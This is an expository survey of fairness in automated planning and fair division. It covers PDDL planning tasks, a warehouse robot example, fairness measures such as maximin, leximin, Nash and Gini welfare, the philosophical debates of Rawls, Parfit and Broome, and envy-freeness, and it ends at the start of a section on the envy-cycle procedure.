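# Fairness as a constraint in automated planning and multi-agent allocation

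## Planning and allocation problems, and where fairness enters them

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that deals with choosing and ordering actions. A planning program, or planner, takes a description of a situation, a set of possible actions and a goal, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. Fair division, an older subject with roots in economics and mathematics, deals with splitting goods or tasks among several parties. The two overlap whenever one program decides who does what or who gets what, such as which robot does which job, which employee works which shift, or which country receives the next shipment of vaccine. The most efficient solution often gives one party all the work or leaves another with nothing. Researchers on fairness in planning and allocation try to define what is wrong with such solutions precisely enough for a program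 to use, and to build planners that avoid them. They study how benefits and burdens are distributed among parties, which is separate from the better-known problem of bias in programs that classify people.

### Planning tasks

A *state* is the set of facts that hold at some moment, such as "the blue robot is at location 7". An *action* has preconditions, which are facts that must hold before anyone can execute it, and effects, which are facts that it makes true or false. It usually also has a cost. If pre(a) stands for the preconditions of action a, add(a) for the facts it makes true and del(a) for the facts it makes false, then an agent can execute a in state s only if s contains all of pre(a), and the new state is

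s′ = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a),

that is, the old state with some facts struck out and others written in. A planning task consists of the available actions, an initial state and a set of goal facts. A *plan* is a sequence of actions. It is valid if executing it from the initial state ends in a state that contains every goal fact, and its cost is the sum of the costs of its actions. A valid plan of minimum cost is optimal.

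Most researchers write planning tasks in a standard notation, the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). A PDDL description has two parts, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, explain. The domain file defines the types of object, the relations between them and the actions. The task file lists the particular objects, the initial state and the goal. Below is one action, lightly adapted from a warehouse example in *Fairness in Multi-Agent Planning* by Pozanco and Borrajo (2022):

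```
(:action do-hammer-job
  :parameters (?r - robot ?p - hammer-site ?h - hammer)
  :precondition (and (at ?r ?p) (has ?r ?h))
  :effect (done ?p))
```

Names that begin with a question mark are variables. A robot can do the job if it is at the site and holds a hammer, and afterwards the fact `(done ?p)` is true. Replacing the variables with the blue robot, location 1 and the golden hammer gives one concrete action. The effect includes the site but not the robot, so the state holds no record of who did the job. A goal built from such facts can therefore be met whether or not the plan spreads the work among the robots.

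Finding a valid plan is easier than finding an optimal one, and different systems now lead on the two problems. Corrêa and colleagues gave language models and classical planners 360 new tasks modelled on those of a planning competition. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245, and the best classical planner solved 234. Classical planners still led by a wide margin on optimal planning. *PDDL2.1* (Fox and Long, 2011) added time and numeric resources to PDDL for the 2002 competition, so a task can include how long an action takes or how much fuel it burns.

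### Several agents and one common goal

In multi-agent planning, every action belongs to an agent. The survey *Cooperative Multi-Agent Planning* by Torreño, Onaindia and colleagues (2017) defines a cooperative task by its agents, the possible facts, a separate set of actions for each agent, the initial state and a common goal. The agents in this model have no interests of their own. They share the goal, which is, in the survey's words, "never assigned to some particular agent".

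That definition does not specify how the work is divided among the agents. Write π for a plan, πᵢ for the actions in it that agent i executes, and c for cost. Since only one agent executes each action, c(π) is the sum of the individual workloads c(πᵢ). A plan with workloads 9, 0 and 0 therefore has the same cost as a plan with workloads 3, 3 and 3, and a planner that minimizes total cost may return either. If the uneven plan had a total cost one unit lower, the planner would have to return it over the even one.

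This happens in Pozanco and Borrajo's warehouse example. A company controls three robots, blue, green and orange, on a grid with eight numbered locations, each with one job. The jobs at locations 1, 2 and 3 require a hammer, and the warehouse has two hammers, one golden and one grey. Moving to a neighbouring square takes one unit of energy and one time step, while picking up a hammer or doing a job takes negligible energy and time. The robots cannot put a hammer down, so at most two of the three can ever do hammer jobs.

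| What the company minimizes | Blue robot | Green robot | Orange robot | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total energy | 7, 4, 1, 2, 3, 6, 5, 8 | nothing | nothing | 9 units |
| Time until all jobs are done | 7, 8, 5, 4, 1 | 6, 5, 2, 3 | nothing | 6 steps |

Pozanco and Borrajo list location 5 under both robots in the fastest plan. Only one of them needs to do that job, so the split is either five jobs to three or four to four. The plan uses at most 12 units of energy, because neither robot can make more than six moves in six steps. The orange robot stays idle under both objectives. Pozanco and Borrajo also ran a standard planner on 180 competition problems, and it tended to use only one or two agents.

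### Planning under uncertainty

A fixed sequence of actions is enough for the warehouse robots because their actions never fail. When actions can fail, the agent needs a *policy*, a rule that gives the action to take in each state, regardless of how the agent got there. The usual model is the Markov decision process (MDP). Like a planning task, it has states and actions, but an action can lead to different states, each with some probability, and each step yields a numerical reward. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (Boutilier, 2011) presents MDPs as a common framework for problems from AI planning, operations research, control theory and economics. The standard aim is to find a policy that maximizes expected total reward, often with later rewards discounted.

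*Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams* (Chang, Baraka and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a robot hands out kits of work to two people in rounds. The state consists of the number of kits of each type still waiting and the number each person has received, and the reward arrives when no kits are left. The reward can therefore depend on who got what, which the state in the hammer action above does not record.

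With one reward function, "best policy" has a clear meaning. *Remembering to Be Fair* by Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2023) instead uses a separate reward function for each stakeholder, meaning anyone whose benefits or burdens count. Stakeholders may prefer different policies, and the MDP does not determine whose preference prevails. The model also does not specify who carries out the actions, so a stakeholder may be one of the agents or someone who only waits for a delivery.

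### Allocation problems

Without the grid, the routes and the order of events, the warehouse problem becomes an allocation problem of deciding who gets which jobs. In the notation of *Fair Division of Indivisible Goods* (Amanatidis, Aziz and colleagues, 2022), there are n agents and m items that cannot be divided or shared. An allocation A = (A₁, …, Aₙ) gives each agent i a bundle Aᵢ, with every item in exactly one bundle. Each agent i has a valuation function vᵢ that assigns a number to every possible bundle. The valuation is additive if the value of a bundle is the sum of the values of its items.

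Items are *goods* if no agent gives them a negative value and *chores* if no agent gives them a positive one. *How to Fairly Allocate Easy and Difficult Chores* (2021) gives everyday examples of both, such as an estate split between heirs and household work split between roommates. Some items fit neither class because one agent values them positively and another negatively, so *Fair allocation of combinations of indivisible goods and chores* (2018) lets the sign of an item's value differ between agents.

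Economists' minimum standard for an allocation is *Pareto efficiency*, which means that no other allocation makes someone better off without making anyone worse off. Suppose that Ann and Ben have two chores to divide. The first takes Ann 1 unit of effort and Ben 4, and the second takes Ann 4 and Ben 1. If each does the chore that is easier for the other, both put in 4 units, and a swap would help both, so the allocation is not Pareto efficient. If Ann does both chores, she puts in 5 units and Ben puts in none. Any change would give Ben some work, so this allocation is Pareto efficient even though Ann does everything.

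Allocation theory has sharper results than planning, partly because it takes valuations as given, while a planner usually has to work them out. In the warehouse, the cost of a set of jobs depends on the route between them, so costs are not additive. A robot already at location 7 may be close to location 4, while another has to cross the floor. One robot's options also depend on what the others have picked up. An allocation that gives each of the three robots one hammer job looks balanced, but no plan can carry it out. Guarantees from allocation theory therefore must be proved again before they are applied to plans.

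### Why anyone should mind an idle robot

Leaving the orange robot idle or working the blue one hard wrongs neither robot, but the company may still prefer a more even plan. Pozanco and Borrajo mention deterioration, since a machine that does everything wears out first, and robustness, meaning the number of goals the team still achieves if a robot fails. If the blue robot breaks down at the start of the cheapest plan, no job gets done. In the fastest plan, the green robot would still finish three or four jobs.

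Engineers sometimes sacrifice a good deal of performance for such benefits. *Phase-Adaptive LLM Framework with Multi-Stage Validation for Construction Robot Task Allocation* (2025) describes a configuration for building-site robots that gives an even workload a weight of 70% and task success only 30%. It accepts success rates 10 to 20% lower in return for even wear and less dependence on any single machine. These are ordinary business costs, so a company that knew the cost of wear and the probability of a breakdown could add both to the cost function and minimize the total without referring to fairness.

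When tasks are allocated among people, total output reflects only some of the harm caused by unfairness. According to Chang and colleagues, earlier studies found that unequal division of tasks made members of human-agent teams less satisfied with their working relationships. *Multi-Armed Bandits with Fairness Constraints for Distributing Resources to Human Teammates* (2019) cites research in which perceived unfairness reduced job satisfaction and provoked retaliation, though people also tended to accept unequal shares that matched unequal contributions. But a worker who does eight jobs while an equally able colleague does none has grounds for complaint even if output never suffers.

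Fairness also depends on which burdens are counted. In Habibian and Losey's *Encouraging Human Interaction with Robot Teams* (2022), 11 people cleared tennis balls from a table with two robot arms. The fair version of the program gave the person an equal share and did not penalise an uneven split between the arms. Participants clearly preferred it to a version that gave them two of the three balls, or the farthest one. Among 50 people who only watched videos of teams, 77% favoured the fair team when fairness meant an equal number of subtasks, but only 47% did when it meant equal distance travelled. These small studies of brief tasks suggest that people care much more about some inequalities than others, and care more when the burden is their own.

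The people most affected by a plan may do none of the work. Alamdari and colleagues give the example of delivering vaccines to two countries, where the moral question concerns the countries rather than the lorries. Similarly, if each location in the warehouse belonged to a different customer, the customer at location 8 would wait longest under the most efficient plan, and balancing the robots' workloads might not help that customer at all.

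Legislators have begun to treat automated task allocation as a matter of workers' rights. Mondaq's *The EU Platform Work Directive* describes the first EU-level rules on it, which require platforms to disclose when they use such systems and to keep meaningful human oversight. These requirements do not specify what a fair division of tasks would be. Member states had until December 2, 2026, to write the rules into national law, according to Parekh and Bell's *EU Platform Work Directive*.

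### The other meaning of "fairness"

In the planning literature, "fairness" usually means an assumption about the outcomes of actions, not the equitable treatment of agents. The assumption is that if an agent takes an action in the same state infinitely often, each of the action's possible outcomes occurs infinitely often. *Stochastic Fairness and Language-Theoretic Fairness in Planning on Nondeterministic Domains* (Aminof, De Giacomo and Rubin, 2019) introduces it with the example of the action "remove block A from the table", which sometimes fails and leaves the block where it was. A policy of trying until the action works succeeds only if the failures cannot go on forever. *Flexible FOND Planning with Explicit Fairness Assumptions* (Rodriguez, Bonet and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes a *strong* solution, which reaches the goal even if an adversary picks the outcomes, from a *strong-cyclic*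 solution, which may loop and is certain to reach the goal only under the fairness assumption.

The term is also used in program verification, where a fairness assumption excludes some infinite runs of a system from consideration (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018, *Progress, Justness and Fairness*). In one of the paper's examples, one part of a program sets a number to zero and another part repeatedly increases it. A run in which the first part never executes is "unfair", and a verifier can prove that the number eventually reaches zero only by excluding such runs.

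This is far too weak to serve as a rule about sharing turns, although it sounds like one. A scheduler that gave one part of the program a single turn in every million steps would satisfy it, and so would the warehouse plan in which the blue robot does everything. Pozanco and Borrajo explicitly distinguish their sense of fairness, a property of how a plan divides the work, from the older sense in the planning literature, an assumption about the effects of actions.

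### Choosing, encoding and checking

Making a planner fair in the distributive sense involves three separate jobs, and each can fail while the others succeed.

Somebody has to choose a notion of fairness, and a better search algorithm does not settle that choice. *A Unified Framework for Analyzing and Optimizing a Class of Convex Fairness Measures* (2022) notes that no measure is universally accepted, and Alamdari and colleagues call the definition a design choice with normative and political implications. Even the warehouse example requires this choice, because equal numbers of jobs and equal energy use are different targets, and eight jobs do not divide evenly by three.

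To encode the chosen notion of fairness, the modeller must first make the relevant facts available to the planner, for instance by adding to the state a count of the jobs each robot has done. The requirement can then become a condition on acceptable plans or a term in the quantity that the planner optimizes. PDDL has supported both since version 3.0, which Green outlines in *PDDL 3.0*. It expresses conditions as *constraints*, which every valid plan must satisfy, and optimization terms as *preferences*, which a plan may violate for a stated penalty.

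The last step is to check the plan, and fairness needs a separate test from validity. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan from a language model through VAL, a program that tests whether a plan is valid, because language models don't guarantee it. The lowest-cost warehouse plan would pass such a test because it completes all eight jobs. Testing it for fairness means computing each party's share and comparing the shares with the chosen notion of fairness.

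A plan can pass that comparison too and still seem unfair to the people in it. Chang and colleagues built a fairness measure from teammates' abilities and preferences, optimized it correctly, and tested it with six participants in a simulated bakery. The measure did not reliably match what the participants considered fair from their own position in the team. The problem was the choice of measure, so the researchers designed another.

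## What counts as a fair distribution of work or benefits

A fairness measure ranks divisions of work or benefits by comparing what each party gets. Common measures can give different rankings even for the eight warehouse jobs. Three possible divisions are (8, 0, 0), (4, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 2), where the numbers are the jobs that the blue, green and orange robots do. We ignore the routes and hammers for now and assume that a job is worth having, as it would be for freelancers paid for each one.

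### The main measures

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the shares of the n parties, and let x₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ x₍ₙ₎ be the same shares sorted from smallest to largest.

- *Equal shares* requires x₁ = x₂ = … = xₙ.
- *Smallest gap* minimizes max xᵢ − min xᵢ, the distance between the largest share and the smallest.
- *Maximin* maximizes min xᵢ, the share of the worst-off party.
- *Leximin* compares the ordered lists one entry at a time, starting with the smallest. The list with the larger entry at the first difference ranks higher.
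- *Nash welfare* maximizes the product x₁ × x₂ × … × xₙ. Some authors use its nth root, which gives the same ranking.
- *Generalized Gini welfare* maximizes w₁x₍₁₎ + … + wₙx₍ₙ₎, where w₁ ≥ … ≥ wₙ ≥ 0, so that the smallest share gets the largest weight.

Three robots cannot do equal numbers of eight jobs, so equal shares is impossible here. The other measures give these scores, with Gini weights of 3, 2 and 1:

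| Measure | (8, 0, 0) | (4, 2, 2) | (3, 3, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Gap (smaller is better) | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Minimum | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Ordered list, for leximin | 0, 0, 8 | 2, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 3 |
| Product | 0 | 16 | 18 |
| Gini welfare | 8 | 14 | 15 |

Maximin ranks (4, 2, 2) and (3, 3, 2) equally, so a planner that only maximizes the minimum could return either division. Leximin and the smallest gap both rank (3, 3, 2) higher. Pozanco and Borrajo, who adapted maximin and the smallest gap to planning, use these two divisions to show that the measures differ. They call the smallest gap "proportional equality", although it involves no proportions.

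Economists have a standard reason for preferring (3, 3, 2), the Pigou–Dalton condition. As the philosopher John Broome defines it in *Lessons from economics*, the condition holds that a transfer from a better-off party to a worse-off one is an improvement if it does not reverse their positions. Moving one job from the blue robot to the green one is such a transfer, and it turns (4, 2, 2) into (3, 3, 2). Maximin violates the condition because it depends only on the worst-off party's share. The gap violates it too once there are four parties, since (6, 4, 2, 0) and (6, 3, 3, 0) have the same gap. Leximin always satisfies it, and so does Gini welfare if the weights strictly decrease. Nash welfare satisfies it only when every share is above zero. For example, (8, 0, 0) and (7, 1, 0) both score zero, as does every division when there are fewer jobs than parties.

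Generalized Gini welfare is a family of measures, each defined by its weights. According to *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning* (2020), weights of 1, 0 and 0 give maximin, and weights that decrease infinitely fast give leximin. *Fair Resource Allocation in Weakly Coupled Markov Decision Processes* (2024) adds that equal weights give the plain total. For eight whole jobs, weights of 100, 10 and 1 are enough to reproduce leximin exactly, because the other two robots can never gain enough to offset the loss of one job by the worst-off robot.

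If the weights decrease gently from the smallest share to the largest, a large gain for one party can outweigh losses to the others. Under weights of 3, 2 and 1, shares of (10, 1, 1) score 15 and shares of (2, 2, 2) score 12. Nash welfare, the product of the shares, also ranks (10, 1, 1) higher, by 10 to 8, while maximin, leximin and the gap between the largest and smallest shares all favour (2, 2, 2). Any positive, strictly decreasing weights satisfy the usual conditions of efficiency, impartiality and equity, according to *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026), so those conditions do not determine how much a large gain for one party should count.

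When results are uncertain, the modeller must also decide whether to average before or after applying the measure. If a coin toss decides which of two people gets a single item, each has an expected share of one half, so the minimum expected share is one half. But one person always gets nothing, so the expected minimum is zero. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues for applying the measure to expected shares, which treats equal chances as equal shares.

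### When the jobs are burdens

For workers on a fixed salary, an extra job is usually a burden, so most of the measures must be reversed, though the gap measure stays the same. Instead of maximizing the smallest share, maximin for burdens minimizes the largest load, which is 8, 4 and 3 in the three divisions. It therefore ranks (3, 3, 2) above (4, 2, 2), which tie when the planner maximizes the smallest share. Leximin for burdens minimizes the largest load, then the second largest, and so on. The Gini version minimizes a weighted sum of the loads, with the greatest weight on the largest.

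Maximin can produce absurd plans when it treats a burden like a benefit. Pozanco and Borrajo define a workload version that maximizes the smallest cost incurred by any agent. They note that arbitrarily bad plans can then be optimal, because a robot can raise its workload by driving in circles. They therefore optimize the plan's cost together with its fairness.

Nash welfare is the hardest of these measures to adapt to workloads. Minimizing the product of the loads selects (8, 0, 0), whose product is zero, and maximizing it rewards extra work. A modeller could instead give each robot an energy budget and multiply the amounts left over, but then the result depends on the budget. Suppose two robots can have loads of (6, 1) or (4, 4). With a budget of 8 each, the even division has the larger product, 4 × 4 = 16 compared with 2 × 7 = 14. With a budget of 20 each, the uneven division does, 14 ×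 19 = 266 compared with 16 × 16 = 256.

### What to count, and for whom

Applying a fairness measure requires first deciding what to count, such as jobs, effort or time. If three of the eight jobs take 3 units of effort each and the other five take 1, a (3, 3, 2) division could give one robot all three heavy jobs, for efforts of 9, 3 and 2. A (4, 2, 2) division could produce efforts of 4, 6 and 4. The (3, 3, 2) division has the smaller gap in jobs, 1 against 2, but the larger gap in effort, 7 against 2. Counting time can give yet another result, because a robot waiting for a hammer spends time but no effort.

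Even counting the jobs each agent does requires a rule for which agent gets credit. Pozanco and Borrajo credit each goal to the first agent that makes it true. Under that rule, a robot that spends its day fetching parts for the others may get no credit.

Numbers that stand for how well people's lives go must meet a stricter condition. In *Equality or Priority?* (1995), the philosopher Derek Parfit stipulates that each unit is a roughly equal benefit whoever receives it, so a rise from 9 to 10 benefits someone as much as a rise from 99 to 100. Money usually fails this test because the same sum does more for a poor person than for a rich one. A planner that equalizes pay or parcels is therefore not equalizing wellbeing.

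Whether an allocation is fair can also depend on which parties are counted. Balancing the robots' workloads, for example, may do nothing for the customers who are waiting. Parfit describes moral views on which only those who help to produce a good have a claim to a share of it, which excludes children and others who cannot contribute. Other views include everyone, wherever they live. A modeller who balances the robots' workloads and ignores the customers needs a reason to leave the customers out, and the fairness measure does not provide one.

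### Rawls and the worst-off party

The best-known defence of giving priority to the worst off comes from the political philosopher John Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice*, he denied that a larger sum of advantages for many can outweigh sacrifices imposed on a few, and so rejected minimizing total cost regardless of who bears it. His alternative, the difference principle, permits social and economic inequalities only when they most benefit the least advantaged.

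In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagines people choosing together the principles that will govern how their society divides its benefits, without knowing which position they will occupy. Each wants to do as well as possible but has no interest in outdoing the others. Rawls argues that they would choose to make the worst position as good as it can be, because any of them might end up in it.

The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the maximin principle serve as a basis for morality?*, replied that people in that situation should maximize their expected utility, which leads to a form of utilitarianism. He also objected that maximin discriminates against the legitimate needs of anyone who enjoys good fortune. For example, maximin ranks (2, 2, 2) above (1, 100, 100). Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, stressed that maximin as a standard of fairness is very different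 from maximin as a rule for choosing under uncertainty, and offered reasons for the standard that do not rely on the rule. This weakens Harsanyi's point about expected utility but does not answer his objection about people who enjoy good fortune, such as the two at 100.

Rawls's text also leaves some doubt about whether the principle is maximin or leximin. If some people can gain while the worst off stay the same, maximin ranks the two outcomes equally, while leximin ranks the one with the gain higher. Parfit found three incompatible answers in Rawls's book and concluded that leximin was the real view, because people who might turn out to be better off would have no reason to refuse a gain that makes nobody worse off. Shenoy and Martin cite the passage in which Rawls explicitly states the leximin version, which starts with the worst-off group and works up to the best-off one.

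Rawls's reasons for the difference principle do not automatically justify using maximin to assign warehouse shifts, though there may be other good reasons to do so. As Parfit notes, the difference principle applies to the basic structure of society, operates alongside principles of equal liberty and equal opportunity, and concerns a representative member of the worst-off group rather than particular individuals.

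### Equality, priority and levelling down

Suppose three robots have loads of (5, 4, 3) under one plan and (5, 5, 5) under another. The second plan reduces the gap from 2 to 0, so a planner that minimizes the gap will choose it, even though two robots do more work, none does less, and the total rises from 12 to 15. Minimizing the largest load does not prevent this, since the largest load is 5 in both plans. Leximin and the Gini measure both select (5, 4, 3).

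The Gini index, a common measure of income inequality, has the same defect as the gap. It divides inequality by the total, and *Optimizing generalized Gini indices for fairness in rankings* (2022) points out that minimizing it does not generally give Pareto-efficient results. Maximizing Gini welfare with positive weights does, because this welfare rises whenever someone gains and nobody loses.

Parfit called the philosophical version of this problem the *levelling-down objection*. It applies to anyone who thinks it is bad in itself for some people to be worse off than others. Such a person must accept that blinding everyone who can see would be in one way an improvement, even though it would help no blind person. Most egalitarians also value wellbeing and agree that the blinding would be wrong overall, but this does not answer the objection, which is that the blinding would not be an improvement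 in any way.

Parfit offered two responses. The first is that inequality matters only when it results from unjust treatment, so equality that benefits no one has no value. The second is the *priority view*, on which benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. Parfit compared them to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe because of their altitude, not because other people are lower down. Likewise, the priority view gives extra weight to benefiting people who are badly off in absolute terms, whether or not anyone else is better off.

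Equality and priority often support the same choice. Either could justify preferring a world where everyone is at 140 to one where half are at 100 and half at 200. They differ on levelling down, which means making the better-off worse off without benefiting anyone, because the priority view gives no reason for it.

Egalitarians have answered by attacking the assumption behind the objection. In *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection*, Temkin identifies this as the claim that one situation cannot be worse than another in any respect unless it is worse for someone. Temkin's counterexample is a world in which the most evil people fare better than the most saintly. Many would find that bad, even if it is not worse for any individual than the alternative. If such an outcome can be bad without being worse for anyone, then so can unfairness. Temkin therefore accepts that a world in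 which everyone is blind is better in one respect than a world in which only some are, but denies that anyone should bring it about.

Moderate egalitarians hold that the loss from levelling down always outweighs the gain in equality. Parfit thought this a serious position because removing a larger inequality by levelling down generally means destroying a larger benefit. A moderate could prefer an outcome with half the people at 100 and half at 200 to one with everyone at 100, yet prefer everyone at 100 to half at 70 and half at 200. Parfit (2012) later argued that a moral theory can rank outcomes correctly and still be wrong about which facts make an outcome better.

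A planner outputs only an overall ranking, so the moderate position may be all that matters for it. A modeller can express that position by minimizing total cost plus λ times the gap. Then (5, 4, 3) scores 12 + 2λ and (5, 5, 5) scores 15, so levelling down is preferred only if λ is above 1.5. Any λ below 1 rules out levelling down in every problem of this kind, because extra work adds at least one unit to the total for each unit it takes off the gap. The drawback is that a planner with λ below 1 also rejects any change that adds more to the total than it takes off the gap, even one that would relieve an overworked employee.

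Broome doubts that the levelling-down objection separates equality from priority. One can rewrite any theory that assigns numerical values to outcomes, even one based on priority, as total wellbeing minus a penalty for inequality. Take the priority formula √w₁ + √w₂ + √w₃, where w is wellbeing, and lower wellbeing from (2, 2, 4) to (2, 2, 2). The total falls from 8 to 6 and the formula's value from about 4.83 to 4.24, so the penalty falls from 3.17 to 1.76. Levelling down thus improves one term of this theory as well. The penalty is a crude measure of inequality, since it is still 1.76 when everyone is equal. A cleaner measure is the gap between average wellbeing and the level that would be exactly as good, according to the formula, if everyone had it. For (2, 2, 4), the average is 2.67 and that level is about 2.59, and the gap also shrinks under levelling down, reaching zero when everyone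 has 2.

Broome distinguishes the views by *separability*, the condition that a choice affecting only some people does not depend on how well off the others are. Suppose two of three people can have either 8 each or 4 and 15. With Gini weights of 3, 2 and 1, the even option wins by 24 to 23 if the third person has 0, but loses by 60 to 62 if the third person has 20. Nash welfare favours the even option whatever positive amount the third person has, because 8 × 8 is more than 4 × 15. Leximin is separable too. By this test, Nash welfare and leximin express priority, while Gini welfare expresses a concern with relative position.

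### Claims and needs

*Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that minimum welfare, Gini welfare and Nash welfare are all anonymous, so swapping the names of the parties does not change the score. This is appropriate when nobody has a special claim, but not when some parties are entitled to more than others. If contracts entitle one full-time worker and two half-time workers to paid jobs in the ratio 2:1:1, the fair division of eight jobs is (4, 2, 2), and (3, 3, 2) gives the full-time worker one job too few.

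Broome set out a theory of such cases in the 1990 essay "Fairness", which Piller explains and defends in *Treating Broome Fairly*. Some reasons for giving a person a good are duties owed to that person, and Broome calls these reasons *claims*. Parents owe their children attention, for example, so the children have a claim to it. Fairness requires satisfying claims in proportion to their strength.

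Wintein and Heilmann (2024), in *How to be absolutely fair Part I*, make the rule more precise by distinguishing a claim's strength from its amount. If person i has a claim of strength sᵢ to an amount aᵢ, the rule requires

xᵢ = λ sᵢ aᵢ,

with the same λ for everyone. In one of their examples, Romeo owes 20 to Abram and 60 to Benvolio but has only 40 left. The claims are equally strong, so each creditor should get half of what he is owed, 10 and 30. In another, Anna and Beta have built a project worth 20, Anna working one day a week and Beta three. Each has a claim to the same 20, but Beta's is three times as strong, so the fair shares are 5 and 15.

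The rule fixes the ratio but leaves λ open. Romeo could give Abram 5 and Benvolio 15 and keep the other 20, or even give them nothing, and still be perfectly fair in Broome's sense. This is levelling down again, and Broome accepts it because on his theory fairness is only about how people fare relative to one another. He treats the satisfaction of claims as a separate moral requirement that can outweigh fairness. Wintein and Heilmann instead build this requirement into fairness, so Romeo must first satisfy the claims as far as he can and then divide what he has in proportion. For a planner, the two accounts mostly lead to the same result, provided the modeller includes the requirement to hand everything out. When the good cannot be divided, Broome's theory sometimes recommends a lottery.

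Only some needs give rise to claims. In Piller's example, a cook who needs an onion may have a claim on a neighbour he has helped, but not on most other people. Someone must therefore decide which needs create duties, and for whom, before a program can allocate by need. Parfit instead interprets distribution according to need as a form of the priority view. If the aim were to make everyone's life equally good, making healthy people's lives worse would serve it as well as treating the ill would.

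The people with the most urgent needs can also be better off overall than others. Parfit imagines a choice between slightly relieving a painful illness that afflicts the rich and subsidizing seaside holidays for the poor, where everyone involved would prefer the holiday to that much relief. Someone who still chooses to relieve the illness gives priority to urgent needs rather than to worse-off people. Maximin applied to overall wellbeing would lead to the opposite choice.

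### Comparing one person's utility with another's

Robots' loads have a common unit, such as jobs or energy, but people's utilities may not. Broome explains that in much of economic theory, a utility function merely represents one person's preferences, and its zero point and unit are arbitrary. Multiplying all of Ann's utilities by ten doesn't change her preferences, but it can change which allocation counts as fair.

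Suppose that option P gives Ann 2 and Ben 5, while option Q gives Ann 4 and Ben 3. Maximin, the smallest gap and Nash welfare (the product of the two numbers) all select Q. If Ann's numbers are multiplied by ten, P becomes (20, 5) and Q becomes (40, 3). Maximin and the smallest gap now select P, but Nash welfare still selects Q, by 120 to 100, because both products grow by the same factor. If 10 is instead added to Ann's original numbers, the products are 60 for P and 42 for Q. Nash welfare then selects P, so it depends on where the zero on her scale is set.

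| Measure | What must be comparable between people |
|---|---|
| Pareto efficiency; envy-freeness (nobody prefers another's bundle) | Nothing |
| Nash welfare | Nothing, but each person's scale needs a meaningful zero and meaningful ratios |
| Total utility | Sizes of gains and losses |
| Equal utility, maximin, leximin | Levels, meaning who is worse off |
| Smallest gap, Gini welfare | Levels and sizes |
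| Proportional claims | Strengths of claims, not utilities |

Leximin and Nash welfare can produce very different allocations. Suppose there are ten identical items, each worth 1 to Ann and 9 to Ben. Leximin gives Ann nine items and Ben one, so that both reach a utility of 9, while Nash welfare gives them five each. Leximin's division is reasonable if Ann really needs nine items to be as well off as Ben is with one, but absurd if Ben simply used bigger numbers on a form. *When Maximum Nash Welfare Becomes Strongly Fair* (2026) proves more generally that, when items have only two possible values, leximin's guarantees against envy become arbitrarily weak as the ratio between those values grows.

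Nash welfare still requires more information than a ranking of the items. *Easier, but Not Easy* (2026) studies people with lexicographic valuations, who value each good more than all their lower-ranked goods together. Even then, the lower-ranked goods matter. A planner that assigns the top goods in the best possible way and then hands out the rest can end up with only 1/√2, or about 71%, of the best achievable Nash welfare.

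Broome observes that philosophers who write about equality nearly always assume that wellbeing is comparable between people, though some economists deny it. Even if it is comparable, how to measure it is contested, and an important theorem depends on the answer. Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if three conditions hold, overall value must be a sum, u₁(w₁) + … + uₙ(wₙ), with one term for each person's wellbeing. The conditions are that each individual's good follows the standard axioms of expected utility, that the overall good does too, and that a prospect is better overall if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else.

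Anyone who accepts all three conditions must reject Gini welfare as a measure of overall value, because each person's term in it depends on their rank. That leaves a priority view or utilitarianism. On a priority view, each u flattens as wellbeing rises, so a unit of wellbeing adds more to the total when it goes to someone worse off. On utilitarianism, u is wellbeing itself, as Harsanyi believed, so the best distribution has the largest sum of wellbeing, and dividing it equally has no value of its own.

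## Envy-freeness, and when no allocation can satisfy it

A planner that maximizes Nash welfare or minimizes the largest load always has a best available division to return. A planner that must satisfy a fairness condition may have nothing to return, because the condition can exclude every division. This happens even in tiny problems with *envy-freeness*, the central condition in fair division. An allocation is envy-free if no agent prefers another agent's bundle to its own:

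vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ) for all agents i and j.

Each agent judges both bundles by its own valuation, so the condition involves no comparison between one agent's utility and another's.

If two agents want the same indivisible good, giving it to either one makes the other envious, as Epoch AI's *Existence of EFX Allocations* points out. Throwing the good away would prevent envy, so researchers usually require an allocation to hand out every item. Agents with identical valuations can avoid envy only if all their bundles are worth the same, so three identical robots cannot divide eight equal jobs without envy.

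### Envy up to one item

Researchers responded by tolerating envy that disappears when one item does. For goods, an allocation is *envy-free up to one good* (EF1) if, for every agent i and every non-empty bundle Aⱼ,

vᵢ(Aᵢ) ≥ vᵢ(Aⱼ \ {g}) for some good g in Aⱼ.

If envy disappears whichever good we take out of Aⱼ, even the one that agent i values least, the allocation is also *envy-free up to any good* (EFX). For chores, the item comes out of the envious agent's own bundle, as Zhang explains in *EFX Allocations for Three Agents and Seven or Eight Chores* (2026). If cᵢ is agent i's cost function and Aᵢ is not empty, the inequality is

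cᵢ(Aᵢ \ {g}) ≤ cᵢ(Aⱼ).

EF1 requires this for some chore g in Aᵢ, and EFX requires it for every chore in Aᵢ.

Suppose Ann and Ben inherit a car, which they both value at 10, and two bicycles, which they both value at 1 each. If Ann gets the car and a bicycle, Ben values his share at 1 and hers at 11. Removing the car from her share would leave 1 and end his envy, so the allocation is EF1. Removing the bicycle instead would leave 10, and he would still envy her, so it is not EFX. Giving Ann only the car and Ben both bicycles is EFX, because removing her one item leaves nothing to envy. Ioannis Caragiannis, one of the researchers who proposed EFX, describes it in Quanta Magazine's *With a Counterexample, Mathematicians Show That It's an Unfair World* (2026) as the available property "closest to fairness".

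For eight equal jobs and three identical robots, both EF1 and EFX allow the division (3, 3, 2) and exclude (4, 2, 2). A robot with four jobs would still have three after dropping one, which is more than the others' two.

### The envy-cycle procedure

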